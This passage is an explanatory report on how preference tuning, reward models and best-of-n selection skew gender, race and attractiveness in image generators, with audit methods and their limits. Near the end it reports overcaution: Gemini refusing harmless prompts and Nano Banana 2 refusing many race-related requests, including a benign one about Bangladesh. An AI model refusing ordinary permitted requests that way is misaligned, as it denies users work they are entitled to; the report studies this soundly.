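After the main training, developers often adjust an image generator so that people like its images better. This preference tuning can change who appears in the images, even if nobody involved meant to judge people. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) checked the 18 models on a leaderboard of generators that anyone can download. At least 10 had gone through preference tuning, three had not, and the documentation for the other five was unclear.

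### From comparisons to a score

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the usual procedure. People see pairs of images made from the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model learns to give each image a score *r*, so that the chosen image scores higher than the rejected one. In the standard formulation, the probability that people choose image A over image B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

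Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and an output that leads by 1 has a 73% chance. Training then adjusts the generator to raise its average score, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. A newer method, direct preference optimization, tunes the generator on the comparisons without a separate reward model, so it is still exposed to any bias in those comparisons.

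*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains that reward models differ in whose choices they learn from. PickScore learned from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of choices by anonymous web app users who wrote their own prompts. HPSv2 learned from HPDv2, for which annotators ranked images by quality and fit to the prompt. For ImageReward, annotators rated each image's fit to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness before ranking the images. PickScore and HPSv2 started from CLIP, so they may also inherit its associations.

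A reward model can also change the output without any tuning. In best-of-*n* selection, a program generates *n* images for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers* (2026) tests this with two, four and six candidates, and *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025) tests it with 195.

### How a small advantage grows

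Suppose a generator shows groups A and B equally often. Their scores follow bell curves of the same width, but group A's average is higher by δ standard deviations. If *x* is an image's score, measured in standard deviations from the midpoint between the two averages, the odds that the image shows group A are

$$\frac{P(A \mid x)}{P(B \mid x)} = e^{\delta x}$$

With more candidates, the winning score is usually higher, which makes the odds more uneven. The table shows group A's share of the selected images.

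| Candidates per prompt | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 53% | 58% |
| 4 | 55% | 65% |
| 10 | 58% | 72% |
| 100 | 62% | 82% |

A gap of 0.2 is hard to notice in single comparisons, because a random image of group A scores higher than one of group B only 56% of the time. Among 100 candidates, it produces a split of 62 to 38. Only the order of the scores matters, so a gap that is small on the reward model's scale can still have a large effect if all the candidates score about the same.

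Tuning can have a stronger effect. In the ideal case, it multiplies the probability of each image by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, where r is the image's reward score and β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. If group A's scores have the same distribution as group B's, shifted up by δ, the odds of A grow by a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With δ = 0.2, group A's share rises from 50% to 73% when β is 0.2, and to 98% when β is 0.05.

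GRPO, a popular tuning method, also rescales the scores within each batch of images for the same prompt. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) found that when those scores are close together, the rescaling turns tiny gaps into large training signals. In its experiments, this produced heavily oversaturated colours. The paper did not study the people in the images, but a small score gap between groups of people would grow in the same way.

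### From preference data to generated videos

*From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) traced gender bias from human choices through reward models into video generators. The reward models score still images, and developers use them to tune video generators frame by frame.

The researchers first looked at pairs in which one image showed a man and the other a woman. In HPDv2, annotators preferred the man more often for 18 of 26 activities. In Pick-a-Pic, users preferred the woman more often for 11 of 18, which could easily be chance. But *Smoothed Preference Optimization via ReNoise Inversion for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025), which tunes generators on the second version of Pick-a-Pic, gives that result some independent support. It warns that gender stereotypes in the data may make people look overly feminine when the prompt doesn't mention gender.

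Cai and colleagues also report that both datasets favour White people, who account for 43% of the preferences in HPDv2 and 40% in Pick-a-Pic. These figures may just reflect how many of the available images showed White people.

To test the reward models, the researchers used the image generator FLUX to make images of men and women from seven ethnic groups doing 42 activities. Each reward model scored the images against a prompt that named the ethnicity and activity but called the subject only a "person". CLIP, the starting point for all of these reward models, scored images of women slightly higher than images of men, by 0.07 standard deviations. The researchers then tuned copies of one video generator with the different reward models and counted the men and women in each copy's videos.

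| Reward model used for tuning | Men's average score minus women's, in standard deviations | Men's share of videos |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |
| Built to favour men | +1.53 | 98% |
| Built to favour women | −0.74 | 65% |

The last two rows are the best evidence of causation. To train these two reward models, Cai and colleagues assembled 2.94 million pairs, each showing a man and a woman of the same ethnicity doing the same thing. They marked the man as better in every pair for one model and the woman as better for the other. The models differed only in these labels, and the videos changed accordingly.

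The size of the change is harder to predict. HPSv2.1 favoured women only slightly, and its average gap did not differ significantly from CLIP's. Yet tuning with it reduced men's share more than tuning with the model built to favour women did. Tuning may have amplified the small gap, but HPSv2.1 might also reward a style that this generator tends to combine with women. When other developers tuned a related video generator with HPSv2.1 and two video-text models together, men's share rose from 88% to 92%. One reward model's bias therefore doesn't determine the result when it is combined with others.

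Tuning did little to increase ethnic diversity. With prompts that described the subject only as "a person", the chance that two videos of the same activity showed people from different ethnic groups was 14% before tuning and 10% to 15% after tuning with the three existing reward models.

### Score gaps between matched images

Abdel Magid and colleagues compared five reward models: PickScore, ImageReward, HPS, CLIP and VQAScore. VQAScore is the probability that a question-answering model assigns to "yes" when asked whether an image shows what the prompt describes. The test images came from three counterfactual datasets, in which matched images are meant to differ only in attributes such as perceived race and gender. CausalFace contains faces, while SocialCounterfactuals and PAIRS show people in various occupations and other settings. Some matched images also differ in earrings, facial hair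 or background.

For each prompt, the researchers fitted

$$s \approx \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{race} + \beta_2\,\text{gender} + \beta_3\,(\text{race} \times \text{gender})$$

where *s* is an image's score and β₂ is the gap between women and men. The largest gender gaps came mostly from occupations, which made up an average of 27 of the top 30 prompts. The gaps followed US labour statistics, with male faces scoring higher for mostly male jobs and female faces for mostly female ones. Male faces also scored higher for a substantial number of mostly female jobs, but the reverse did not happen. The gaps were smaller in SocialCounterfactuals, where a uniform or workplace can show the occupation. With only a face to go on, a reward model has little besides the person's appearance for deciding how well the image fits "nurse".

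HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest, even for unflattering prompts such as "dishonest". VQAScore ranked White people highest for positive descriptions but much lower for negative ones. CLIP generally ranked Black people last.

These racial rankings may not hold for other images. In the test by Cai and colleagues, HPSv2.0 gave Middle Eastern people the highest scores and White people the lowest. The two studies used different prompts and pictures, and possibly different versions of HPS.

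### What optimisation does to the people shown

To see what the reward models encourage, Abdel Magid and colleagues used a method called ReNO. It leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts the starting noise ε, step by step, to find

$$\varepsilon^* = \arg\max_{\varepsilon} R(G(\varepsilon, p), p)$$

where *G* is the generator, *p* the prompt and *R* the reward model. They ran 100 steps on each of three generators that produce an image in a single denoising step.

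Some of the prompts specified gender and an everyday activity, such as riding a bike or eating a pizza. Optimising for PickScore raised the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Some images ended up showing nudity or sexualised poses that were not in the prompt. The classifier may flag women more readily, but a separate program that measured bare skin also showed an increase 2.3 times as large for women as for men.

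Other prompts named only an occupation and its setting. The researchers searched for starting noise that made the generator show a particular group, such as Black female doctors, and then optimised the score. Optimising for HPS changed 89% of the images of non-White people into images of people who looked White, compared with 76% for ImageReward and 36% for CLIP. Optimising for ImageReward also changed more than 39% of the women into men.

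The generators rarely produce some of these groups from a neutral prompt, so almost any change to the noise might produce a White face instead. To test this, the researchers also ran the method in reverse, lowering the score. Non-White people then mostly stayed non-White, which suggests that the reward models caused much of the shift. However, 100 steps of optimisation favour high scores much more strongly than choosing the best of four images, so the percentages don't show how often ordinary users would see such changes. The race labels also came from CLIP embeddings, which is circular when CLIP is the reward model.

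### Attractive faces

Mannering and colleagues suspected that people mistake an attractive face for a good image. They asked 47 participants to rank sets of four faces and told them that every face was AI-generated, although two in each set were real photographs. Some participants ranked by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Afterwards, the participants rated how attractive each face was.

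Among the real photographs, participants tended to give higher ranks to the faces they found more attractive under both instructions. The effect was stronger for aesthetic preference (p = 0.028 for the difference). Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so the rankings may have influenced the ratings.

Leaderboards often turn such choices into Elo ratings, which come from chess and rise with each win. In simulations based on the participants' choices, attractive generated faces rated 124 points higher than less attractive real ones, equivalent to winning about two-thirds of comparisons. When the real faces were more attractive, they led by 12 points, but the difference in attractiveness was also much smaller. The researchers chose these match-ups to show that a leaderboard could be skewed, so the result doesn't measure how skewed any existing leaderboard is.

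They then tested seven scorers on 16,000 edited faces. For each edit, a program strengthened or weakened one of 40 attributes, such as "blond hair", "young" or "attractive". The researchers correlated the strength of each edit with the change in score.

| Scorer | Attribute with the strongest correlation | Correlation with "attractive" |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | Attractive | 0.68 |
| PickScore | Attractive | 0.64 |
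| HPSv3 | Attractive | 0.52 |
| MPS | Attractive | 0.49 |
| ImageReward | Narrow eyes (−0.39) | 0.30 |
| CLIP | Heavy makeup (−0.33) | Not in the top five |
| LAION-Aesthetics Predictor | Blond hair (0.37) | Not in the top five |

ImageReward's correlation disappeared when the researchers replaced the generic caption with a description of each face. They suggest that the instructions given to its annotators led them to focus less on looks, which fits the user study. Mannering and colleagues treat CLIP and the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor as controls without human preference data, but the LAION predictor was trained on people's ratings of pictures. Its result suggests that such ratings don't always create this bias.

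An edit that makes a face more attractive may also change its age, makeup or image quality, so the researchers also checked real photographs. They used HPSv3 because its training data included real images. Its scores correlated with attractiveness at 0.35 in two datasets, so attractiveness accounts for about 12% of the variation in scores. For images from five generators, some recent and some older, the correlations for HPSv3, HPSv2.1, PickScore and MPS ranged from 0.07 to 0.35. The bias in everyday use is therefore probably weaker than the edited faces suggest.

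Optimising an image generator directly for a reward model's score can make the reward model's bias dominate the generated images. For the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", optimising for HPSv2.1 raised the predicted attractiveness of one generator's faces from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller test with 300 images, 61 faces changed from male to female and three from female to male. Tuning another generator with PickScore also made faces younger and more feminine. The gender changes are consistent with the slight preference for women that Cai and colleagues found in both reward models.

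### Do synthetic test images mislead?

Xu argues that audits that use generated images can get both the direction and the size of a scorer's bias wrong. A generator may change the lighting or level of detail along with a person's skin tone, and a scorer may respond to those differences rather than to skin tone.

The skin-lightness test that Xu ran on the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor avoids this, because it compares each photograph only with edited versions of itself. Scores should rise steadily as the skin gets lighter if the scorer favours light skin, but fall whether the skin is lightened or darkened if it penalises editing. Xu also ran the test on PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward, using the same 210 real faces and 54 generated ones.

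Xu also simulated best-of-four selection and measured how far it shifted skin tone compared with a random choice. The table gives the shift in degrees of the individual typology angle, where a negative shift is toward darker skin.

| Scorer | Generated faces | Real faces |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Aesthetics Predictor | −26.1° | +0.2° (not significant) |
| HPSv2 | −14.3° | +4.3° |
| PickScore | −5.2° | −3.2° |
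| ImageReward | −0.2° (not significant) | −1.3° (not significant) |

On real faces, PickScore penalised lightening and darkening the skin about equally, as the LAION predictor mostly did. PickScore also penalised the same lightness changes outside the skin. Xu calls this a preference for fidelity, but PickScore gave higher scores to strongly blurred photographs, and the pattern did not hold clearly for ImageReward or HPSv2.

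HPSv2 scores real faces with lighter skin about 0.002 points higher, a difference Xu considers too small to matter. But HPSv2 scores span a narrow range. Mannering and colleagues found standard deviations of about 0.01 to 0.02 for HPSv2.1 scores on generated faces. If HPSv2 scores vary by a similar amount, 0.002 points would be 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, enough to affect best-of-*n* selection.

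The objection applies most directly to the score gaps that Abdel Magid and colleagues and Cai and colleagues found between matched generated images. Those images could differ in quality as well as race, which might help explain why the two studies rank racial groups differently for HPS. The gaps also don't reliably show how a scorer would rank real photographs in a training dataset. Xu's results don't refute the racial gaps, as Xu acknowledges. Lightening someone's skin doesn't change their hair or facial features, so it isn't the same as changing their perceived race.

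The objection matters less when reward models select or tune generated images, because those are the images they score. If a generator draws one group with poorer lighting and the reward model penalises the lighting, that group still becomes rarer in the output. The objection also doesn't undermine the increase in sexualised images or the changes in men's share of videos, because researchers measured both directly in the output.

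The attractiveness results are also fairly robust. A scorer that penalised all edits equally would not produce the correlations in the edited faces, because the edits went in both directions. The results for real photographs don't depend on generated images, although attractive people may also appear in better-lit or more professional pictures. A test like Xu's could not easily rule out this effect of picture quality, since making a face more or less attractive usually means changing its shape. When Xu stretched and narrowed bodies in generated images, scores fell as the distortion increased (correlation −0.40) but had almost no relation to body width (0.004).

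## What image generators show when the prompt leaves people unspecified

A prompt such as "a doctor" doesn't specify the person's gender, age or skin colour. The data, filters, guidance and tuning described in earlier sections all affect how these appear in the picture. Audits of finished generators measure the combined effect.

### The fixed-prompt audit

In most audits, researchers write prompts that leave out the attribute they want to study, generate many images from each prompt, label the people in them, and compare each group's share with a baseline such as equal shares or workforce statistics. They need no access to the model's training data or inner workings, so the method also works on commercial generators. It can only find biases that appear with the prompts the researchers chose, a limit that automated prompt search is meant to overcome.

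Two runs of the same prompt give different images, so the measured share is only an estimate. Hoeffding's bound limits how far off it is likely to be:

$$P(|\hat{p} - p| \ge t) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}$$

Here *p* is the long-run share of a group, such as women, in the generator's images, and $\hat{p}$ is the group's share among *n* independent images. Setting the right side to 5% and solving for *t* gives a margin of $\sqrt{\ln 40 / 2n}$. That is about 14 percentage points either way for 100 images, 7 for 400, and 30 for 20. The bound holds whatever the true share is, so the margin is wider than necessary for lopsided results. If 99 of 100 images show men, an exact calculation puts the true share above about 94%.

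Testing many prompts requires wider margins of error. With 50 occupations and 100 images of each, the margin has to grow from 14 percentage points to nearly 20 to give a 95% chance that all 50 estimates fall within it.

Smith and colleagues point out that most audits set a target, such as equal shares, but no limit on how far a generator may deviate from it. Without that limit, an audit can measure a gap but can't determine whether a generator passes. Strict limits take many images to test. Even estimating a share to within 5 percentage points requires 738 images per prompt under Hoeffding's bound.

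In one of the early audits, *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022), Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 images for each of ten descriptions and ten occupations. A classifier labelled 99% of the generated software developers as White, while 56% of US software developers identify as White. All the generated flight attendants looked female, although women are only a slight majority in the job. These gaps are much too large to be sampling error. The prompt "a terrorist" produced brown faces with dark hair and beards, which is consistent with how often crime words appear in LAION captions for Middle Eastern people.

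In 2023, Luccioni and colleagues published a larger audit, *Stable Bias*. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) reports that they also found persistent biases in Stable Diffusion when prompts contained no explicit demographic cues.

### Association tests and composite portraits

Counting people doesn't work well when an image shows nobody clearly or shows several people. *T2IAT* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) avoids counting by adapting the implicit association test from psychology, which measures how quickly people pair concepts such as "career" and "male". The adapted test compares images with other images.

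To test whether a generator associates careers with men, they first generate images from neutral prompts such as "a person focusing on career". They then replace "person" with words for men or women and generate two more sets, *A* and *B*. The association of a neutral image *x* is

$$\mathrm{Asc}(x) = \operatorname*{mean}_{a \in A}\cos(x,a) - \operatorname*{mean}_{b \in B}\cos(x,b)$$

where the cosine similarities come from CLIP's image encoder. If a neutral image has an average similarity of 0.80 to the images of men and 0.76 to those of women, its association is 0.04, toward men. The researchers repeat the procedure for "family" and turn the difference between the average associations of the career and family images into an effect size, as in the association test for CLIP. To check for chance, they shuffle the images between the two topics 1,000 times and count how often the difference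 is larger than the real one.

On Stable Diffusion 2.1, careers were more strongly associated with men than family was, with an effect size of 0.64 (p < 0.001). For science and art, the effect was 0.19 and not significant. In tests with pleasant and unpleasant words, straight people were more strongly associated with pleasantness than gay people (1.11), and dark skin more strongly than light skin (1.24). The published skin-tone result contradicts Balestri, who cites the study as evidence that lighter skin has the more positive association.

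A small human check raises doubts about the science result. Three students looked at 20 neutral images for each topic and judged whether each image was closer to "male" or "female". They chose "male" for 75% of the science images and 30% of the art images. That gap is larger than the one between career images (75%) and family images (40%), so the automated test may have missed a stereotype that people could see. CLIP is a likely source of error because its similarities also depend on backgrounds, poses and its own associations.

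*GLEaN* (Ding, Bent and Wendell, 2026) summarises a generator's output for each prompt as one composite portrait, which readers can understand without statistics. The method aligns many generated faces and takes the median colour of each pixel. With Stable Diffusion XL, an older open model, a classifier labelled only six of 40 composites as female. Composites for criminal and marginalised roles had darker skin than those for white-collar jobs. In an experiment with 291 people in the United States, the portraits communicated the biases as well as a data table did and took 32% less time to view.

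However, a composite does not show how large an imbalance is. Two composites may both look male even if men's faces make up 60% of the images for one prompt and 95% for the other. Six of 40 is a count of prompts, so the share of women among the individual images could be much higher or lower than 15%.

### The default person in commercial generators

Balestri tested what two commercial generators, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, produce when the prompt specifies only a human. In January 2026, Balestri generated 3,200 images from four prompts, each followed by "photorealistic", then used DeepFace to label gender and race. The table shows men's share of the 400 images for each prompt and model.

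| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |
| All four | 70.6% | 6.3% |

The two generators have opposite defaults, and GPT's results change with the prompt's wording far more than sampling error could explain. Changing "a human being" to "someone" lowered men's share by about 72 percentage points, while the margin of error for 400 images is 7 points. GPT's overall figure of 70.6% men therefore depends on which prompts Balestri chose, and it would be 85% without the "someone" prompt.

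DeepFace tends to mistake women for men. This can't explain Gemini's high share of women, but it could have inflated GPT's share of men. If DeepFace mislabelled the same proportion of women here as in the tests by Doh and colleagues, the true share of men in GPT's images for "a person" would be about 53%. The error is probably smaller on these portraits, though, since DeepFace labelled 99% of Gemini's images for the same prompt as women.

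DeepFace labelled most of the people from both generators as White: 95.9% of Gemini's and 96.9% of GPT's. It labelled none of Gemini's 1,600 people as Black or Asian, and 44 of GPT's. Skin tone varied more than the race labels did. For "a person", 71% of Gemini's images fell into the two middle types of the Fitzpatrick skin-tone scale, compared with 6% of GPT's. Makeup accounts for some of this, but DeepFace may also have labelled some people White whom a human would find hard to classify.

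Balestri suggests that Google may have overcorrected for a male bias in its training data, while GPT's images may be closer to what the web contains. Neither company's data are public, so this is a guess. If Google did intervene to increase diversity, it changed the gender balance of the images but barely changed the racial balance.

Most prompts give more context than "a person". Mucher and colleagues adapted a method from US anti-discrimination law that uses proxies for race when data on race is missing. They put 50 places, 50 occupations and 50 surnames into prompts and compared the people in the images with public demographic data for each. Because the comparison data changes with the prompt, the method can show whether a generator reflects real demographic differences between, for example, two cities. Google's Imagen 4 Fast over-represented White people more than Stable Diffusion 3.5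 Large Turbo and FLUX Schnell did, and its skin tones were lighter and more uniform.

Defaults can also change with the scene. *EmergencyBias* (2026) tested seven generators with prompts that described emergencies without specifying anyone's demographics. Most of the people in danger and most of the nearest bystanders were men. A generator that shows mostly women in plain portraits could therefore show mostly men in a rescue.

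### Attractive faces and a hiring experiment

Prompts usually don't specify how attractive a person should be, even when they specify race and gender. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) studied this with 51,300 faces from 27 generators released between 2022 and 2026. Most prompts combined one of 14 racial, ethnic or national labels with a gender and one of eight occupations, and none mentioned looks. Three automated scorers, each trained on human judgments of photographs, rated the faces.

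Faces from 24 of the 27 generators scored higher for attractiveness than photographs of real people on both main scorers. In a separate test, 550 US adults rated 1,374 of the images from 1 to 7. Real photographs averaged 3.10, and all 23 generators with enough rated images also scored higher, by 0.34 to 2.06 points. Reward models' tendency to favour attractive faces is a plausible cause, but the study didn't test it.

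The scores also differed by race. Averaged over all generators and scorers, faces from prompts that specified "White" ranked highest. All three scorers ranked faces from prompts for Nigerian, Black and Ethiopian people in the last three places. The top group varied by scorer, and one ranked Korean faces first.

To check whether the scorers themselves favour White faces, Alvero and colleagues ran them on photographs of real people. They also adjusted the score gap in generated faces for 42 features, including apparent age, skin lightness, image blur, hair and makeup. The table shows how far White faces scored above Black ones.

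| Scorer | Photographs | Generated faces | Generated faces, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCUT | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| MEBeauty | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| CelebA/SwinFace | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.00 |

The generators probably contribute to the gap, because it is much larger in generated images than in photographs. If a scorer added a fixed bonus for White faces, the gap would be the same in both. The adjusted result for the third scorer is hard to interpret, because most of the features used in the adjustment came from the same model as the attractiveness score and may already reflect that score.

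These checks don't rule out every bias in the scorers. Smooth skin and flattering light, both common in generated portraits, might raise a White face's score more than a Black face's. The scores also correlate only moderately with human ratings (0.48 to 0.61). The evidence that generators make people unusually attractive is therefore stronger than the evidence about the exact racial order.

To test whether such images affect how people judge real job candidates, the researchers then asked 570 US adults to evaluate applicants for a customer service job. Everyone first rated four candidates as a baseline. They then saw 12 profiles of real people, which were the same for everyone, mixed with eight whose pictures differed by group. In those eight, one group saw ordinary photographs, another saw retouched versions of them, and the third saw AI-generated faces. The written qualifications were the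 same in all groups.

Participants who saw the AI-generated faces advanced 72.5% of the 12 real candidates to an interview, compared with 77.4% in the group that saw ordinary photographs (p = 0.037). They also rated the candidates 0.15 points lower for hireability and 0.17 points lower for trustworthiness on seven-point scales. Retouched photographs had no such effect.

The researchers had registered the design and main comparisons in advance, which makes the result more credible, but two of the three p-values are only just below 0.05. The eight AI-generated faces they chose were also far from typical, with an average attractiveness rating of 5.75, compared with 2.99 for the ordinary photographs. Retouching was a much weaker change, so the experiment can't show whether equally attractive photographs of real people would have the same effect. A general dislike of AI images is a less likely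 explanation, because participants rated the profiles with AI-generated faces as slightly more trustworthy than those with ordinary photographs.

### Storyboards and comics

A portrait of one person can show whom a generator depicts as a doctor, but not which of two people it depicts making a mistake. In *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation*, Park, Min and colleagues (2026) used prompts that describe two people and leave open which of them has a certain trait or causes a problem. They had six generators produce a photo, a storyboard and a four-panel comic from each of 70 English and 70 Korean prompts, and judged whether each result followed the stereotype, reversed it or stayed neutral.

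Of the photos made by the four commercial generators, 25.9% followed the stereotype. The share was 9.6 percentage points higher for storyboards and 18.2 points higher for comics. Korean prompts gave stereotyped results 7.2 points more often than English ones, averaged over the three formats.

Generated comics contain more stereotypes than generated photos, but also many more reversals, because fewer of them are neutral. In Park and colleagues' results, about 62% of photos were neutral but only 18% of comics, since a story usually has to show who did what. Among the results that did assign the trait to someone, about 69% of photos and 54% of comics followed the stereotype. Park and colleagues conclude that comics amplify stereotypes, but these figures suggest that when generators do assign the trait, their choices are closer to even in comics than in photos.

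Counting also misses differences in how a story explains events. In one example, a truck driver fails to help because he is confused or incompetent, while an optometrist is too busy to help. Another shows a blind person needing practical help and a female nurse depending emotionally on a man. These single examples don't show how common such differences are.

The two open models, FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion XL, had stereotype rates near zero because 93.6% of their images were neutral. The models often left out details described in the prompt. A low bias score is therefore meaningful only if the generator can follow the prompt.

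### Objects and places

Images without people can also reflect assumptions about who they are for. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *When Cars Have Stereotypes*, generated 8,000 images of cars, laptops, sofas and five other objects with five models. Some prompts specified only the object, and others added a group, as in "car for women". A vision-language model recorded attributes such as colour and shape. The researchers then compared how often each value appeared, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

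$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v P(v)\log_2\frac{P(v)}{M(v)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v Q(v)\log_2\frac{Q(v)}{M(v)}$$

Here *P(v)* and *Q(v)* are the shares of images with value *v* for the two prompts, and *M* is the average of *P* and *Q*. The result is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two sets of images have no values in common.

Images from prompts that named no group were most similar to those for middle-aged people (0.222) and White people (0.234), and least similar to those for elderly people (0.302) and women (0.295). This resembles the pattern in captions, where writers tend to leave out whatever they take as the default. The differences are modest, though, and with only 20 images per prompt, two samples from the same prompt would also differ somewhat, so the ranking is more informative than the values. Words such as "White" and "Black" may also change an object's colour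 directly.

Adding a group to the prompt sometimes had an extreme effect. In one comparison, the cars generated for men and women had no body types in common. Men's cars were mostly sedans, and women's were compacts or hatchbacks. In 26.6% of the combinations of object, model and group, all 20 images had the same value for an attribute, such as rose gold for women's laptops. Prompts meant to reduce stereotypes made the images more alike across groups, but also less varied within each group.

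When prompts for images of places don't specify a country, the results over-represent the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and India, according to work by Basu and colleagues cited in *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026). Specifying a country often produces a stereotype of it instead. *GeoDiv* (2026) reports that in most of the image sets it examined, the ground was always dirt or gravel for Nigeria and always grass for the United States. FLUX.1 usually put cars on paved surfaces, except in images of Nigeria and Egypt.

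*Where Do Images Come From?* measured this lack of variety in Stable Diffusion 1.3 with precision and recall. Precision is the share of generated images that resemble real ones from the country, and recall is the share of real images that the generated ones cover. Individual images were fairly plausible, with moderate to high precision, but recall was close to zero, so together they missed almost all of each country's variety.

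### Whether newer generators are less biased

The largest comparison over time does not measure social bias. Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models*, tested 103 openly available models released between August 2022 and December 2024. Each model generated three images of each of 100 random objects. The researchers measured how often a classifier failed to recognise the requested object, how evenly unrequested objects were distributed, and how much the objects in the prompt differed from those in the image. The last of these is

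$$H = 1 - \frac{|X \cap Y|}{|X \cup Y|}$$

where *X* is the set of objects in the prompt and *Y* the set in a caption of the image. If the prompt asks for an apple on a table and the image also shows a tree, *H* is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. By this measure, adding a tree counts as bias.

General-purpose models improved over the period, while models for art and anime got worse. Much of the decline is intentional, because a model tuned to draw certain characters will draw them whatever the prompt. Vice and colleagues also say that Stable Diffusion improved with each major version. Its combined score, where lower is better, was −1.64 for version 1.4, −1.69 for 2.1 and −1.77 for 3.5 Large. But Stable Diffusion XL, released between 2.1 and 3.5, scored −1.45, so progress wasn't steady. These scores don't measure whether the people in the images became more diverse.

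Evidence on whether newer generators are less biased in how they depict people is mixed. In *EmergencyBias*, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image had the lowest overall bias score, at 17.55. The two open models had the highest scores, 36.66 for FLUX.1-dev and 37.12 for the much newer Qwen-Image-2512. Gender bias varied most between models, while skin-tone bias varied less and was substantial in all of them. Balestri's results also suggest little progress on race, since two leading commercial generators still showed almost only White people in 2026.

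The trend in attractiveness depends on whether software or people rate the faces. On automated scorers, the gap between generated faces and photographs shrank from 0.88 to 0.36 standard deviations between Midjourney versions 6 and 8, and from 1.15 to 0.65 between OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and 2. In human ratings, the gap shrank only slightly for OpenAI, from 2.06 to 1.81 points, and grew for Midjourney, from 0.97 to 1.62. The scorers were trained on real photographs, so they may miss what makes newer synthetic faces appealing.

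Comics showed no improvement between the two OpenAI models either. With English prompts, 39% of comics from GPT Image 1.5 and 40% from GPT Image 2 followed the stereotype. With Korean prompts, the shares were 43% and 49%. Each percentage is based on at most 70 images, so these differences are well within sampling error.

### Why an audit measures a product

Users of a commercial generator often don't send their words directly to the image model. A language model may rewrite the prompt first, following instructions from the company. If *u* is the user's prompt and *r* a rewritten version, the share of images showing group *g* is

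$$P(g \mid u) = \sum_r P(r \mid u)\,P(g \mid r)$$

An audit of generated images measures only the final output, which can change even when the image model and its training data stay the same. Suppose a generator shows women in 10% of images for "an engineer" and always follows a specified gender. If the company's software adds "woman" to half the prompts and leaves the others alone, 55% of the engineers will be women.

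*Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (2025) tested prompt rewriting on several image generators, including Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5. With the original prompts, Stable Diffusion 3.5 produced eight sets of four images with no women and four sets with no men. When language models rewrote the prompts, the number of sets missing the under-represented gender was seven with Llama, two with Mistral, one with ChatGPT and none with Claude. A balanced generator would produce a one-gender set of four about one time in eight, so the best three results are hard to rank, but the difference between them and the original prompts is much too large to be chance.

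Prompt rewriting may also reverse the direction of a bias. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (Hammad and Sowah, 2025) found that two Stable Diffusion models favoured men, while OpenAI's DALL-E favoured women. Hammad and Sowah noticed that OpenAI was changing their prompts, and suggest this as the cause. The study was small and didn't test DALL-E without rewriting, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

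The best-known failure of such an intervention was at Google, which suspended the Gemini app's images of people in February 2024, three weeks after adding image generation. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) explained on the company's behalf that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because its users come from all over the world and a request for football players shouldn't always produce one ethnicity. But the tuning also applied where a range made no sense, such as in historical scenes. Over time, the model also became too cautious and refused some harmless prompts. In a note to staff, reported by Michigan Public (2024), Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai called the responses "completely unacceptable" and promised better testing before launch.

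Raghavan describes the app as a product separate from Google's underlying AI models, with its image feature built on Imagen 2. He doesn't say whether "tuning" meant further training, instructions to the app or rewritten prompts. Anyone auditing the app at the time would have found far more diversity in some historical scenes than any archive of pictures contains, but would have been mistaken to conclude that Imagen 2's training data were equally diverse.

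Refusals remain a problem for audits. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) reports that Google's Nano Banana 2 (Gemini 3.1 Flash Image) returned no image for 21.2% of requests, compared with 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT Image 2. For prompts about race, Nano Banana 2 returned no image 44.0% of the time. One prompt it refused on every attempt was "Bangladesh's social environment toward women", which contains nothing violent or sexual.

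Missing images make bias scores hard to compare across generators, because each generator ends up being tested on different prompts. They can also leave a group's share very uncertain. If a generator refuses 44% of requests and a group makes up 20% of the people in the remaining images, the group's share across all requests could be anywhere from 11% to 55%, depending on what the missing images would have shown. Audits of commercial generators therefore need to report refusals, along with the model version, the date, and whether the researchers used the app or the programming interface, since the company can change any step between the prompt and the image.

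## Methods that find biases not listed in advance

A fixed-prompt audit finds only the biases its designer thought to count. An auditor who counts men and women among generated chefs won't notice that every kitchen looks expensive. Other methods have a language model suggest what to count, or search for prompts for which a generator's pictures are unusually similar.

### How OpenBias works

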